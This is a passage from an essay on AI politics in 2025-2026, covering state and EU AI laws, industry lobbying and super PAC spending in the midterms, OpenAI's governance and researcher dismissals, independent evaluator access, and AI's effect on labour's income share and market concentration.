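| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
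| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | August 2026 |

The American laws are weaker than some legislators wanted. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions and let the state sue them over disasters. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated this down to $1 million. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

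None of these laws limits how fast companies can develop AI, although most Americans think development is too fast. This isn't necessarily a failure of representation, because people who say AI is moving too fast haven't said what the government should do about it. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important to promote innovation.

The EU has delayed some AI rules and added others. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These duties cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, so people in the position of the Dutch parents will wait longer for protection. The Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not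 ready. The same amendment banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The main dispute in Washington is whether states should regulate AI at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to adopt. Common Dreams reports that Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with the industry's largest political network, opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt the framework. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that White House officials also pressed a Utah Republican to drop an AI transparency bill, and that he still won his race.

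A national law could suit both the public and the companies, which dislike having to follow different rules in each state, if it was strict enough. It would go against public opinion if it cancelled the state rules and put little in their place. Congress has not settled the question. Gilens and Page found that such delays are not unusual, even for very popular proposals.

### Lobbying and election spending

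Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). On American disclosure forms, lobbyists report one total for each client, however many subjects they raised, so the figure for AI alone may be lower. Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, $5.3 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. By comparison, makers of drugs and other health products report spending more than $300 million a year.

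Companies and executives can also influence elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited money on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors.

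A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of it went towards elections. That condition has limited effect if the gift frees up other money for campaigning.

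AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). They spent $50.2 million of this to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future defeated Bores but didn't get a representative who shared its view of regulation.

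### What the money achieved

A super PAC can have a high win rate without influencing anyone. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. But if a group backs 90 candidates who are certain to win and 10 in evenly matched races, about 95 will win even if its money has no effect.

The cryptocurrency industry used the same strategy. White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the industry's main network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

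The general election went badly for the crypto and AI industries. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White counted 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. Most of the money on the losing side came from crypto, including more than $64 million in one Ohio race, so this is only weak evidence about AI. Sledge found just before the election that the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The most they spent on one such race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. Her opponent Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

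These losses don't prove that AI money has no effect, or that it puts voters off. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Some of the Republicans whom the super PACs supported would probably have lost anyway. Voters' views on AI were clearest in local votes, where people did not have to choose a party as well. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

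Money may matter more in primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and can't use party labels to choose between them. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising for a candidate named Gober, who won a crowded primary. The group may have backed him because he already looked strong, so it is unclear whether the advertising changed the result.

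Donors can also gain access to politicians without changing who wins. According to Citation Needed, White's project, AI companies and executives gave $108,887 directly to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both of whom held safe seats. Giving similar amounts to the leaders of opposing parties makes more sense as a way to get meetings with whichever party wins than as a way to decide an election. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors do get more of these meetings.

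Legislators' fear of opposition could have a larger effect, which spending records would not show. Stan explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) that Leading the Future's backers want to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Suppose ten legislators each have a 30 per cent chance of proposing an AI bill, and seeing $8 million in advertising against Bores lowers this to 20 per cent. The expected number of bills would fall from three to two, but nobody could identify the bill that was never proposed. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the Bores race, in states with and without activity by Leading the Future's network.

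So far, the AI industry's political spending is much better documented than any gains from it. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who can overrule an AI company

Voters do not choose the people who run AI companies, so the public relies more on other checks on their power. OpenAI's founders tried to build one into its legal structure. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to benefit all of humanity, and it added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days with a largely new board. The old board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff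 helped bring him back by refusing to accept its decision, a tactic that can also protect the public from a ruler.

OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. The directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. However, the two boards had nearly the same members at the time of the change, so the directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

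Employees can warn outsiders, but they may lose their jobs first. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

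Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent. Even if OpenAI's secrecy rule was legitimate, enforcing it may have frightened other employees. California's SB 53 may not help in such a case, because it protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company, and METR is neither.

The companies have given evaluators more access, but under conditions the companies set. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential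 information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners act for the state, and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report drew on evidence withheld from the public, which shows why access matters. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits, but not until 2028.

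Courts are another possible check. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Private groups that sue under the state's unfair competition law usually have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when the harm is still in the future. California's Supreme Court made this somewhat easier in 2023, when it accepted that an organisation could count staff time spent responding to a harmful practice as such a loss.

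Even if the plaintiffs overcome that obstacle, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry when legislators have chosen only to make it publish reports. A ruling for the plaintiffs would bring policy closer to the slower pace the majority wants, but most of that majority never asked for a court to decide the matter.

### Wages and market share

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Workers are on course to receive less than half for 2026 as a whole, which would be the first time since records began in 1929. If AI is making employers and governments less dependent on human work, a fall in workers' share of income should be one of the first signs.

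But labour's share was above 57 per cent in 1970 and fell for decades before modern AI. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin identified the movement of labour-intensive production abroad as a leading explanation, and attributed about a third of the apparent fall to how statisticians treat the income of the self-employed. David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that sales had shifted towards very profitable "superstar" firms that need few workers for each dollar they earn. Weaker unions and older kinds of automation may also have contributed. Some economists attribute much of the fall to an accounting change that counts software and research as investment, which raises the recorded income of capital.

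The AI boom could also lower workers' share of income without replacing any workers. If workers receive 50 out of a total income of 100, and chip makers then earn an extra 1 in profit from new data centres, the workers' share falls to 49.5 per cent even though their wages have not changed. To tell this effect apart from the replacement of workers, economists would have to compare wages and employment in jobs that AI can do with those in jobs it can't.

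Companies also dominate the development of AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Universities and governments therefore built few of them, but the figure does not show whether the industry models came from a few companies or from hundreds.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that three companies had 88 per cent of the market for supplying language models to businesses, with Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 per cent and Google at 21 per cent. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. It also estimated that OpenAI's share had been 50 per cent two years earlier, so the leader could still lose its position quickly.

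Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, expect AI to concentrate power further. Copying information costs almost nothing, so the people who produce it struggle to charge for it. AI makes it easier to extract value from other people's work, and most of the gain goes to whoever has enough computing power and capital to use it. Vincent and his colleagues doubt that regulation alone can fix this, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. They propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain with those companies as a group.

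Through such groups, people whose labour had lost its value would still have something to withhold. A newspaper can withhold future reporting, but not the archive a company has already copied. Joint bargaining could also count as a cartel under competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to exempt it explicitly.

### Is this ordinary interest-group politics?

Much of this is common in large industries. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI donors as following the example of crypto, oil and drug companies. The crypto industry spent $170.5 million on the 2026 elections, more than twice as much as AI super PACs did, and that spending can be explained without a theory about losing control of machines. Kornbluh compares AI companies' claim to be too new to regulate with Uber's claim that it did not employ drivers.

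Older theories also predict who wins. A data centre burdens one neighbourhood, whose residents can see the site and know what they pay for electricity, so by Olson's reasoning they should find it easy to organise. A safety audit benefits the public as a whole but falls on only a few companies, which should therefore find it easier to organise than the public does. Voters rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot, while the laws on advanced models came out weaker than some legislators had wanted. Oil companies have similarly had more trouble with opposition to pipelines than with carbon taxes.

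Stigler's theory also suggests a less flattering reason why some companies ask for regulation. A company that already spends heavily on safety might welcome a law that makes its rivals do the same. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says the contest between the two super PAC networks mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The RAISE Act does little to help a company keep out newcomers, however, because it exempts developers with revenue below $500 million.

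Unlike oil executives, who seldom ask governments to make them produce less, leaders of AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders report. The president has resisted one. An AI company could sincerely want to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone, because its rivals would overtake it. On this issue, some elites agree with the public, while other elites stand in the way of a slowdown.

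AI regulators depend more on the companies they oversee than environmental regulators do. An environmental agency can measure an oil spill with its own equipment, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Bank regulation is a closer comparison because examiners need the banks' own records. Legislatures gave bank examiners a legal right to see those records, and they could give AI regulators a similar right to test unreleased models.

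Finance also shows the danger of dependence. In 2008 governments rescued large banks that they blamed for the crisis, because the economy could not run without them. The concentrated-power claim would gain support if a government could not enforce the law against an AI company for the same reason. The European Commission may be the first to learn whether it can, because it now has the power to restrict a model's sale across the EU. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on a model, the Commission will be able to use this power only if they can switch to another supplier.
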